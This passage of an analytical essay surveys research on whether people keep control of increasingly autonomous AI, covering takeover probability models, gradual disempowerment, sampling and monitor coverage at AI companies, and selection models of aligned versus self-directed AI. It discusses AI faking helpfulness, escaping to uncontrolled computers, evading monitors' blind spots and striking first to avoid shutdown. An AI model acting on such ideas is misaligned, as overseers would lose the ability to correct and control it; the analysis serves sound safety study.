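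Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which people spend making decisions. Even if machines did everything else instantly, the project would still take ten days. In Growiec and Prettner's model, human thinking limits growth in a similar way as long as machines can't replace it. Once they can, the economy can grow about as fast as its stock of computers and robots, which Growiec and Prettner expect to be 20 to 30% a year. Growth that fast therefore requires people to hand over high-level decisions to machines as well.

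Growiec and Prettner call this an "AI takeover", but they include cases in which people hand over power willingly, to save money or keep up with rivals. Afterwards people can't interfere, so the outcome depends on the machines' goals. Those goals have to be compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind, which is what the two economists mean by alignment. The machines also have to correct their goals when circumstances change or when people learn more about what is good for them. If p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are bad from the start, and p₄ the chance that it can't correct goals that began well, then:

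p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

To illustrate not knowing the four probabilities, Growiec and Prettner set each to 50%, which gives about 19%. The chance of machine dominance is higher, at p₁p₂, or 25%, because it includes the happy outcome, in which people still can't overrule the machines.

The argument about bottlenecks is sound about speed, but it doesn't prove that people must lose the power to intervene. Shareholders don't approve every purchase a company makes, yet they can dismiss the board. If people in the example spent one day on the project instead of ten, it could still run up to 100 times faster than before, and a veto they rarely used would take even less time. Growiec and Prettner answer that competition will remove even small delays, since anyone who drops the last human check gains an advantage. On this account, the handover results from rivalry, so a law or treaty that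 bound all the rivals could prevent it. People could also accept slower growth. A harder problem is that they might not know when to use their veto if they no longer understood what the machines were doing.

### Would people push back?

Gradual scenarios describe societies that put up little resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) considers this their main fault and concludes that they are unlikely to unfold as smoothly as described. Jedlička examines the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which all the feedback loops make matters worse, and argues that they leave out several social mechanisms that could slow, divert or reverse the process.

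People act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not those beliefs are true, just as depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Such beliefs can grow into organised movements. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, so they will probably adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. A single political decision can set a technology's course for generations, as an 1846 law did for the width of British railway tracks. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resent a machine telling them what to do.

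Each of these mechanisms could send a country down a different path. A gradual worldwide loss of control without serious conflict would require all of them to have little effect, so Jedlička finds it implausible. The upheaval might even come before the technology. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, which might lead people to restrict AI so severely that the expected breakthrough never happens.

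This is a good argument that the decline wouldn't be smooth, but a weaker one that people would keep control. A history full of riots and reversals could still end with machines in control, and Jedlička accepts that some paths would. A failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and people who depend on AI for income or companionship may defend it. The machine-breakers' direct impact was also often short-lived. Workers later gained political rights partly because states needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Protest is therefore much more likely to succeed while strikes still cause disruption and soldiers can still refuse orders. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely protest is to come in time.

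Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that noticing the problem would be enough to reverse it. A country that limits automation to protect its citizens' influence may lose wealth and military strength to one that doesn't. Voters who ask the state to protect their incomes become more dependent on it, and if they ask it to protect them from manipulative AI, they give it more power over what they read and hear. A reversal is still possible despite these drawbacks, especially if it begins early and the leading countries act together.

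### Owners and AI advocates

Even if workers lose their influence, the people who own the machines might keep theirs. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that when wages vanish, the income goes to the owners, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

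Ownership is less secure than this suggests. It depends on the state to enforce it, and people who live entirely on investments have no wages to fall back on if the state stops. Owners can also fail to keep up with rapid change. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and lost power to entrepreneurs. Rulers can also keep formal authority after losing real power, as the British monarch, who still signs every law, has done. But Parliament won power from the Crown only after a civil war and the execution of Charles I, so the example does little to show that rulers lose power without noticing.

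Davidson's point about the few at the top therefore seems right, but it is little comfort to anyone else. If a small group of owners and officials could still overrule the machines, the outcome would be human supervision, much like the committee's rule in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But most people would have gone through the same loss of wages and then of influence as voters.

Ordinary people might do better if each had an AI system to argue for their interests, an idea that Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest exploring. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares this to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have loyal human advocates, while other people and organisations in the city pursue their own growth and security. The advocates can see what is happening, but they would need votes, property or legal rights to bargain with,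 which monkeys lack. People still have all three, so AI advocates would be most useful if people got them soon and used them to protect those rights.

Davidson also thinks that a slow process gives people time to respond, with AI's help, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI may be good for people. Both points depend on how well the AI is aligned. Davidson finds the argument for gradual loss more convincing if AI doesn't seek power but is slightly unreliable. In one version of this argument, about 20 companies compete to sell such systems, customers come to prefer AI that flatters them, and those who warn about the trend lose business or change their minds.

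### How could anyone tell?

A falling labour share wouldn't be enough to show that people were losing control, because ordinary automation can lower it too, and people might live well on dividends while keeping control. Heavy reliance on AI advice wouldn't be enough either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, judges deference by whether it leaves users with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that aren't really their own. For armed forces, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and warns that people may not detect it until they have already given up authority.

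Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex laws become. These figures would show how much people had delegated. To find out whether people could still take back control, observers would have to watch what happened when people tried. Under ordinary automation, a parliament that raises taxes on AI companies gets the money, and a ministry that rejects its software's plan can carry out another. If people were losing control, such attempts would fail more and more often, or officials would stop making them because they would do too much harm. Governments ignored voters long before AI, so the trend would be better evidence of AI's effect if it were strongest where governments depended least on workers and their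 taxes.

If officials never overrule their software, the software may always be right, or the officials may have stopped checking. A ministry could find out by mixing deliberately faulty recommendations with the real ones and counting how many its staff caught. If that number fell year after year while the ministry delegated more, people there would be losing control, even if its services ran well.

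## Will people go on supervising machine labour?

Supervision could erode in these ways, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to become the main kind of human work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" to mean that, like electricity and the internet, it may transform society, but over decades and with people in charge. They present this as the median outcome and don't give a probability for it.

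### Slow adoption

AI changes the economy only after companies have turned a new method into products and organisations have learned to use them. Better models do little to speed up that learning. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

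Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool that the software company Epic made for detecting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in such settings to stay slow because of failures like this and the regulation meant to prevent them.

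Their figures on everyday use are less persuasive now because they predate agents that can finish long pieces of work on their own. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption also gives people more years as supervisors, but doesn't show that they would keep the job afterwards.

### Capability and power

The distinction between capability (what an AI system can do) and power (the ability to change one's surroundings) matters more for the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely, but deny that it must become more powerful. Like Carlsmith, they think human power depends heavily on tools and knowledge, and they regard AI as another such tool. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable system will gain power, so they concentrate on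 giving it good aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

An AI that could run a bank better than its directors would still have little power over the bank if it could only read the accounts and draft advice. It would gain power if the directors let it move money without their approval. Intelligence therefore need not bring control, but to keep control the directors would have to withhold that permission even when a rival bank grants it to its own AI.

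Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be far better than people at the jobs that matter most. Machines beat people at chess partly because speed matters there, but the two researchers predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge overall. If they are wrong about persuasion, supervision would be much harder, because the machine could persuade its supervisors to go along with it.

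On this view, more and more jobs will consist of telling machines exactly what to do and checking that they did it. Factory work has already changed this way. Many people who would once have made things by hand now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive the change, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They point to Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious competitor Waymo. But regulators took away the licence, so the example supports regulation at least as much as the market.

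The essay leaves out military AI, where commanders may have the strongest reasons to remove human supervisors because they are slow. Its analysis also ends with a world where AI is far more advanced than today's but short of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually define it, and they say they don't know what comes after that world. Their argument therefore supports human supervision for some decades, but not permanently.

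### Revisions in 2026

In the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human help. The essay had stated this condition less plainly.

The lecture also gave new evidence that agents need supervision. Over about two years, their accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% may get the same 70% of tasks right every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, somebody has to check all its work.

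Software engineers use agents more than most people, yet Narayanan argues that agents aren't replacing them. Writing code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI wrote the code instantly and changed nothing else, a project would still take two-thirds as long as before. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who leaves the lifting to the machine but stays in control of it.

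*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shares Kulveit and colleagues' doubt that people would find new kinds of work if machines took over brain work too. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan answers that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, but that people will keep the work in between, such as figuring out what to do next, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. This is a good reason to want a person there, but it doesn't show that the person would handle a surprise better than a later machine.

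Narayanan told the same audience that AI was still far behind people in creativity. AI agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which makes his claim harder to defend, at least in mathematics. However, Narayanan had expected AI to advance fastest where results are easy to check, and a computer can check a proof.

By November the emphasis had changed further. The 2025 essay argued that keeping control of AI didn't require drastic policy interventions, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for dramatic institutional change. They still expect organisations to adapt more slowly than models improve. They are also testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and in the first results expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

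The prediction that human supervision will last has thus become more of a plan to preserve it. In the July lecture, Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, and that avoiding it would take hard political work.

### When machines supervise more cheaply

The economist Pascual Restrepo considers the more distant world that *AI as Normal Technology* leaves open. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work without human guidance, if they have enough computing power. They do physical work by controlling machines. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is:

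X = L + Q ÷ α

Here L is the work people do, Q is the computing power spent on the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Because the human and computing contributions are added, no task strictly needs a person.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless more of that work gets done or its price rises without limit. Examples might be producing energy, moving goods and making decisions. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays fixed. This might include hospitality, the arts and the work of judges.

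In the model, only computing power grows without limit, not the supply of human labour. As in Growiec and Prettner's model, leaving decisions to people would hold back growth, so computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, including decision-making. People may go on working alongside computers, but growth no longer depends on their labour.

Competition also limits what a human supervisor can earn. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of supervision costs $30, a firm won't pay a person more than $30 for that hour, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Total wages still don't fall below their level before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but they could if people and machines also compete for land and energy.

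The model gives no dates, but Restrepo's figures allow a rough illustration. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower estimate for the brain, the world's workers are equivalent to:

3.5 billion × 10¹⁶ = 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations a second

The workforce's computing capacity is 35,000 times that of the computers. If the computers' capacity doubled every year, it would match the workforce's in about 15 years, and labour's share of income could then be at most half. After about 22 years, the share could be at most 1%. The higher estimate for the brain adds nearly seven years to both dates. AI may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, so the dates could easily be wrong by decades.

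In Restrepo's model, the economy no longer needs human supervisors, but this doesn't show that people would lose the power to overrule machines. Nearly all the income in the model goes to whoever owns the computers, and he suggests that the public could own them or share in the returns. Here, as in Growiec and Prettner's argument, a rarely used human veto could survive if the law stopped competitors from avoiding it.

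### How much have AI companies delegated?

AI companies are a good place to watch this pressure, because they get the newest models first and compete fiercely. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured, so the rise to 26% shows that people still supervise Claude, but less closely than before.

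IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did them and how much AI they used, and separate Claude models rated the level of automation. Using Claude models to judge Claude's own contribution is an obvious weakness, but a constant bias would be unlikely to make a flat trend look so steep.

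In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents on their own completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People were therefore still needed for many of these tasks, but for a smaller share than in March.

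Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They find that companies are close to delegating all of the work, and that AI already does most of the review. Senior staff still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model, though there are early signs of change here too. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people chose only the direction.

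Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. The same work could finish in a fifth of the time if nobody had to reply, so there is strong pressure to reduce human involvement. Some leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without people in 2027 or 2028. They may be too optimistic, but they clearly don't see a need to keep people involved at every step.

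Anthropic has also described a future in which people keep choosing the direction while AI does nearly everything else. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company believes it is on this path, with firms of 100 people eventually doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. It adds that human review of code is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### What can fifty people check?

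Some illustrative numbers show why review becomes a bottleneck so quickly. A company runs 10,000 agents, and each takes 100 consequential actions a day, such as changing a customer's account. Fifty people each check 200 actions:

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 actions a day

50 × 200 = 10,000 checks a day, or 1%

In an eight-hour day, that leaves 2.4 minutes for each check. Checking every action at the same pace would take 5,000 people, one for every two agents. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend human approval of every action. They expect that in most cases such approval would either become a formality or lose out to a less safe competitor.

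If the staff choose which actions to check at random, they are much more likely to find a common fault than a rare one. The chance that they check at least one of n faulty actions is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one faulty action, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Random sampling can therefore reveal an agent's repeated faults, but it would almost certainly miss a single disastrous action.

AI monitors can help people choose which actions to check. Suppose 1,000 of the million actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 990 harmful actions and 9,990 harmless ones. If staff check 10,000 of the flagged actions, they will see about 900 harmful ones, compared with about ten if they chose 10,000 of the million at random. But if the monitor shares the agents' blind spots, nobody will look at the mistakes it misses.

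The company could guard against this by using 1,000 of its daily checks on randomly chosen actions that the monitor had passed. If the monitor began to miss half of the harmful actions, these checks would have about a 40% chance of including a missed one on any given day, and a 97% chance within a week. Staff would still have to recognise it as harmful in 2.4 minutes.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitor examined every action before it went ahead. The monitor checked more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week afterwards, and a person sees about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see about 0.0001% or less of agent activity at Anthropic.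 They put the share sent on for review at 0.001 to 0.01% for OpenAI's coding agents.

People may still be in charge even though these shares are tiny, since most agent actions are probably trivial or easy to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system access only to what it needs and making its actions reversible wherever possible. If the company in the example could undo all but 1% of its agents' actions, its 50 people could check all of that 1%. Deciding what an agent may do without permission can matter more than hiring more reviewers.

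### Who can stop the work?

People who can't watch every action may still be able to stop the whole operation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had already paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face.

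These pauses are better evidence of control than a written policy would be, because people gave an order that delayed their own project and the work stopped. But the 35 seconds a halt takes are counted only from when somebody gives the order. Anthropic's agents together make about 370 decisions a second, so they would make another 13,000 before the halt took effect. They could make millions more before anyone noticed a problem. Stopping a research project for 11 days is also much easier than switching off machines that run a country's hospitals or power grid.

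A company that pauses alone risks falling behind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require the leading companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and would allow the government to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

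The waiting period is the most directly relevant to supervision because it would give people time to study a model before it began to shape its successor. Two or three months may not be enough if the model can hide its faults, but it is far longer than competition would otherwise allow. It is uncertain whether any such law will pass. Ghaffary reports that President Trump responded to Amodei's September call by dismissing fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejecting new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. To do so, each company would have to give up some of the speed it could gain by removing people, without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same.

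Outsiders also need a way to check whether supervision is real. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could compare the published figures with what staff actually do.

### When supervision becomes nominal

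Supervision is nominal when people are still called supervisors but can no longer change what happens. A reviewer may approve everything because they have no time to read it, or because the work is too difficult to follow. Pistillo and colleagues quote one AI company's admission that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

A loss of human supervision would be harder to see if agents chose the research questions. A reviewer can test whether a program works, but has no such test for whether a year's research was worth doing. An agent with slightly wrong aims could waste money on unhelpful safety experiments, or favour designs that make later models harder to monitor, and each decision might look reasonable by itself. People could then approve every project without knowing what the research as a whole was for.

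Supervisors can also lose the skills they need. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and gradually lose what ability they had. Narayanan recommends learning a task before using AI for it. Organisations could similarly have staff regularly do some of the work themselves, as airlines make pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This takes time and money, so firms under heavy competition are likely to drop it unless regulators require it of everyone.

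## Under what conditions could people and autonomous machines coexist?

People could lose the ability to supervise machines and still coexist with them, rather than fall under their rule, if neither side could get rid of the other at will and both had lasting reasons to keep the peace. Machines might have such reasons if they still needed people, gained more from trading with people than from robbing them, or cared about people for their own sake.

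### Needing people

Butler expected machines to be kind to people as long as they depended on them, but dependence alone doesn't make kindness advantageous. A machine that uses its own resources to support people's health or power supply leaves them better able to maintain every machine, so its rivals benefit without giving up any resources of their own. Lo and Zhao, who work at the MIT Sloan School of Management, built their November 2026 model to find out when helpfulness could survive this competition.

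The basic unit of the model is the AI instance, which is enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. Instances with the same training and infrastructure form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, which might last from three months to a year, an instance earns resources that can be used to create more instances. Lo and Zhao call an instance "aligned" if it uses some of these resources to provide a service to people, and "self-directed" if it uses them all to make more copies. Their definition depends only on what a system does, so an AI that helped people just to win their support would still count as aligned.

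Self-directed machines usually multiply faster than machines that help people. Occasionally, though, a whole lineage fails at once because its copies share a software flaw or a power source, or because governments shut them all down together. Many machines then need outside help to recover, and people prefer to restore the ones that have been useful to them. Helping people therefore slows a lineage's growth in ordinary times but makes it more likely to recover from such a failure.

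The insurance is valuable because growth compounds. A lineage that shrinks to a tenth of its size has to double more than three times to recover. In the long run, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth outgrows the others, even if another makes more copies per cycle on average.

An example with made-up numbers shows the effect. Four periods in five are normal, and a failure strikes in the fifth.

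| Lineage | Normal period | After a failure | Average multiple | Growth over four normal periods and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | × 2 | × 0.1 | 1.62 | × 1.6 |
| All aligned | × 1.6 | × 1 | 1.48 | × 6.55 |
| 91% aligned | × 1.64 | × 0.92 | 1.49 | × 6.58 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest average but grows least, because each failure wipes out most of what it gained. If a share f of a lineage's instances are aligned, its long-run growth rate is:

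0.8 ln(2 − 0.4f) + 0.2 ln(0.1 + 0.9f)

Raising the aligned share, f, slightly slows growth in normal periods but makes failures less severe. The two effects balance when 0.32 ÷ (2 − 0.4f) = 0.18 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9f), which gives an f of about 0.91.

Suppose machines then learn to repair themselves. After a failure, self-directed instances now keep 0.6 of their former number instead of 0.1, while aligned instances stay at 1 because people were already restoring them in full. The best aligned share falls to zero. Over the same five periods, a wholly self-directed lineage grows 9.6-fold, while a wholly aligned one still grows only 6.55-fold. In Lo and Zhao's equations, by contrast, self-repair helps both kinds of instance equally, so the decline is more gradual. Adding 0.5 to both would lower the best share to about 0.47, and it would reach zero only when self-repair added slightly more than 1. Helpful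 lineages become rarer in this example because helping people no longer gives them a growth advantage, not because any machine turns against people.

### Two thresholds

Whether any alignment survives depends on how accurately people aim their help and how well machines can manage without it. Let p be the chance of a failure in each cycle and c the share of its resources that an instance gives up by helping. After a failure, people restore an aligned instance with probability s and, by mistake, a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let h be the machines' capacity to restore themselves, divided by people's capacity to restore them. If people offer nothing except restoration, selection sustains some alignment only when:

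s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h) + p] ÷ [(1 − p)c + 2p]

The same condition can be written as a limit on self-repair:

h < (2s − 1)p ÷ [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, people have to choose correctly about 86% of the time for alignment to hold, even if the machines can't repair themselves. If people never make a mistake, alignment still disappears once the machines' capacity for self-repair reaches about 20% of people's. This protection could therefore fail well before machines can maintain themselves without people.

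The machines could cross the threshold without better technology. If the number of human repair crews stays fixed while the number of AI instances doubles, the expected human help per instance halves, which doubles h. If h starts at 5%, a little over two doublings would be enough.

A lineage can also repair itself with resources it would otherwise have used to support people. In Lo and Zhao's model the switch is abrupt. Selection favours devoting nothing to people as soon as the same resources would provide more protection through self-repair.

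People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and people who don't check benefit from the work of those who do. Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection among people, which would take generations. It could happen much faster among companies, since a firm that skips expensive evaluations still benefits from its rivals' evaluations.

### Enough alignment to survive

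Some alignment may not be enough. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they become, people survive in the long run only if the aligned share exceeds:

harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

If aligned activity helps people nine times as much as the same amount of self-directed activity harms them, the required aligned share is 10%. With the same failure rate and cost as before, people would have to choose correctly about 92% of the time instead of 86%, and self-repair would have to stay below about 10% of human capacity instead of 20%. At 90% accuracy, selection would sustain an aligned share of only about 8%, so people would still die out. If the benefit and harm were equal, the required share would be 50%,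 but restoration alone could sustain at most 20%, even if people always chose correctly.

In this model, people can go extinct only if machines can outgrow them without human help. Machines that can't repair themselves at all can't drive the human population to zero. As the human population falls, people restore fewer machines, so the next failures reduce the number of machines and people can recover. People survive even if the machines do little for them, though their lives may not be comfortable.

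Between these cases, the outcome depends partly on chance. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with identical starting conditions and different random failures, and people came out ahead in 52% of them. Frequent early failures can help people. In one history, five early failures held the machines back while the human population grew and became better able to reward helpful systems. In another, there was only one failure in the same period, and the machines outgrew people before enough of the machines were aligned.

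### Can control replace dependence?

People can act before systems fail, because at present they decide which systems to deploy and copy. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty on the growth of any system that people judge to be self-directed. In their example, people misjudge one system in ten. Being genuinely helpful reduces a system's growth by 10%, only appearing helpful reduces it by 15%, and escaping to computers that people don't control reduces it by 20%.

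A penalty below about 12% is too weak, because systems still gain by ignoring people. Above about 56%, honest systems lose so much from wrongful punishment that systems faking helpfulness overtake them. Better judgement helps more than harsher punishment. If people misjudged only one system in a hundred, any penalty above about 10% would favour genuine helpfulness, with no upper limit.

The effects of even successful control fade once people stop maintaining it. If they lift the penalties and restore systems indiscriminately, a fully aligned type that gives up 5% of its growth falls to about 8% of its original size relative to a self-directed type after 50 normal AI cycles, or roughly one human generation. The decline can be much slower if restoration is better targeted. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the average aligned share was still at least 87% a human generation after control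 ended, although it was on course to fall to between 20% and 48%. Decades of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that it would last.

Control also requires some people who can manage without AI, a skill that seems wasteful when machines are reliable. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao find that the share of people who remain independent of AI under selection equals the chance of a severe AI failure divided by the disadvantage of staying independent. If such a failure had a 3% chance of occurring in each human generation and independence carried a 30% disadvantage, only 10% of people would stay independent.

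### A model of mutual benefit

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives a more hopeful account based on mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. People depend on AI for memory, prediction and physical help, while AI systems depend on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. The theory assigns each pair of a person and an AI system a compatibility score, which is high when each supplies what the other needs.

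The state of this society includes everyone's physical security, trust and social standing, as well as how far the AI systems have developed. Chakraborty combines these into one coexistence score:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

Here, S is safety, U is mutual benefit, R is the ability to reverse decisions, D is the AI systems' freedom to develop, C is conflict, and the Greek letters are weights. In the model, society always moves in the direction that raises J fastest. Chakraborty proves that society will then settle into a single stable state if governance and other restraints are stronger than the tendency of mutual benefits to reinforce each other.

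This setup assumes away most of the problem. Nobody in the model pursues private goals at the expense of the common score, but a real machine might harm people for its own gain even if that lowered the score. The proof also counts any resting point of the score as a "coexistence equilibrium", so it shows that society would settle down, but people might be badly off once it had.

The simulations are less reassuring than the proof. Chakraborty ran a simplified model from 1,225 starting points, of which 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a state with little benefit for anyone. AI mostly came to dominate when it was already highly developed at the start. The proof doesn't cover this simulation, because if its condition for a single stable state had held, every starting point would have led to the same result.

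Removing governance lowered an index of coexistence from 0.991 to 0.320. Very heavy governance lowered it to 0.352, partly because the index counts AI development as a component of coexistence. A society that kept its machines weak would therefore score low even if people were happy with it.

The two models differ most on dependence. Chakraborty assumes that people and machines depend on each other, whereas Lo and Zhao ask what happens as machines stop needing people. Their question matters more in the long run, because robots may eventually provide the energy and maintenance that Chakraborty expects people to supply.

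Lo and Zhao also make assumptions that are open to challenge. They count every self-directed instance as harmful, but a machine that ignored people might not harm them unless it wanted their land or energy. If self-directed machines were harmless, people would survive in the model even without alignment. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would keep growing without AI, which is doubtful given how far birth rates have fallen. The machines in their model don't plan ahead, so none of them pretends to be helpful while building up its capacity for self-repair.

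Both results of roughly 52% reflect the settings that were chosen, not the real odds of coexistence. Lo and Zhao also measure survival by population, so a world of eight billion well-fed people with no say in anything would pass their test, even though machines dominated it.

### What could people sell?

In Lo and Zhao's model, people can keep even self-repairing machines helpful by rewarding them with resources in normal times as well as restoring them after failures. If helping uses 10% of a system's resources and people reward the right systems 95% of the time, a reward worth about 11% of those resources is enough to make full alignment the winning strategy. When they tried 400,000 random combinations of assumptions without such rewards, only 2.4% produced enough alignment for human survival. With a 20% reward, 36.4% did. These percentages depend on guessed ranges and aren't probabilities,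 but they show how much rewards help.

People can keep paying machines only while they have something machines want. One reason to think they will have it is comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone can be worthwhile even if they are worse than you at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in earnings. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her and both are better off.

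Machines could hire people for the same reason, but whether they would depends on which resource the machines are short of. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live.

Suppose an AI would need an hour of computing time to repair a server, and that hour could earn it $50 elsewhere. If a person can live on $10 an hour, the AI and the person both gain from any wage between $10 and $50. Now suppose the scarce resource is electricity. If a robot uses two kilowatt-hours on the repair and supporting a person for the same hour takes ten, the AI has no reason to hire the person.

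Comparative advantage implies that some trade between people and machines would benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that either side can live on the proceeds. Horses kept their comparative advantage after lorries arrived, because there was always some load a horse could have pulled to free a lorry for better work. But the horse's work became worth less than its feed and stable, and owners stopped breeding most working horses.

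Human wages could fall below subsistence in the same way. Suppose the machine time that replaces an hour of human work costs $20 and halves in price every two years, while a person needs $4 an hour to live. Wages would fall below that level in less than five years. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so the main danger, as in Restrepo's model, is the price of things that machines also need, such as land and energy.

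Unlike horses, people can own property, so they could live on rent, as in Tegmark's libertarian utopia. This would work only as long as the machines, or whoever controlled them, respected people's property rights.

### Rights that make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein argue that people should protect their own safety by giving legal rights to AIs. At present AI systems are property. A company with a partly misaligned AGI would want to switch it off or retrain it, and an AGI that expected this would have a reason to strike first. People, expecting that, would have a reason to strike even sooner. The two authors describe the situation with invented payoffs:

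| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

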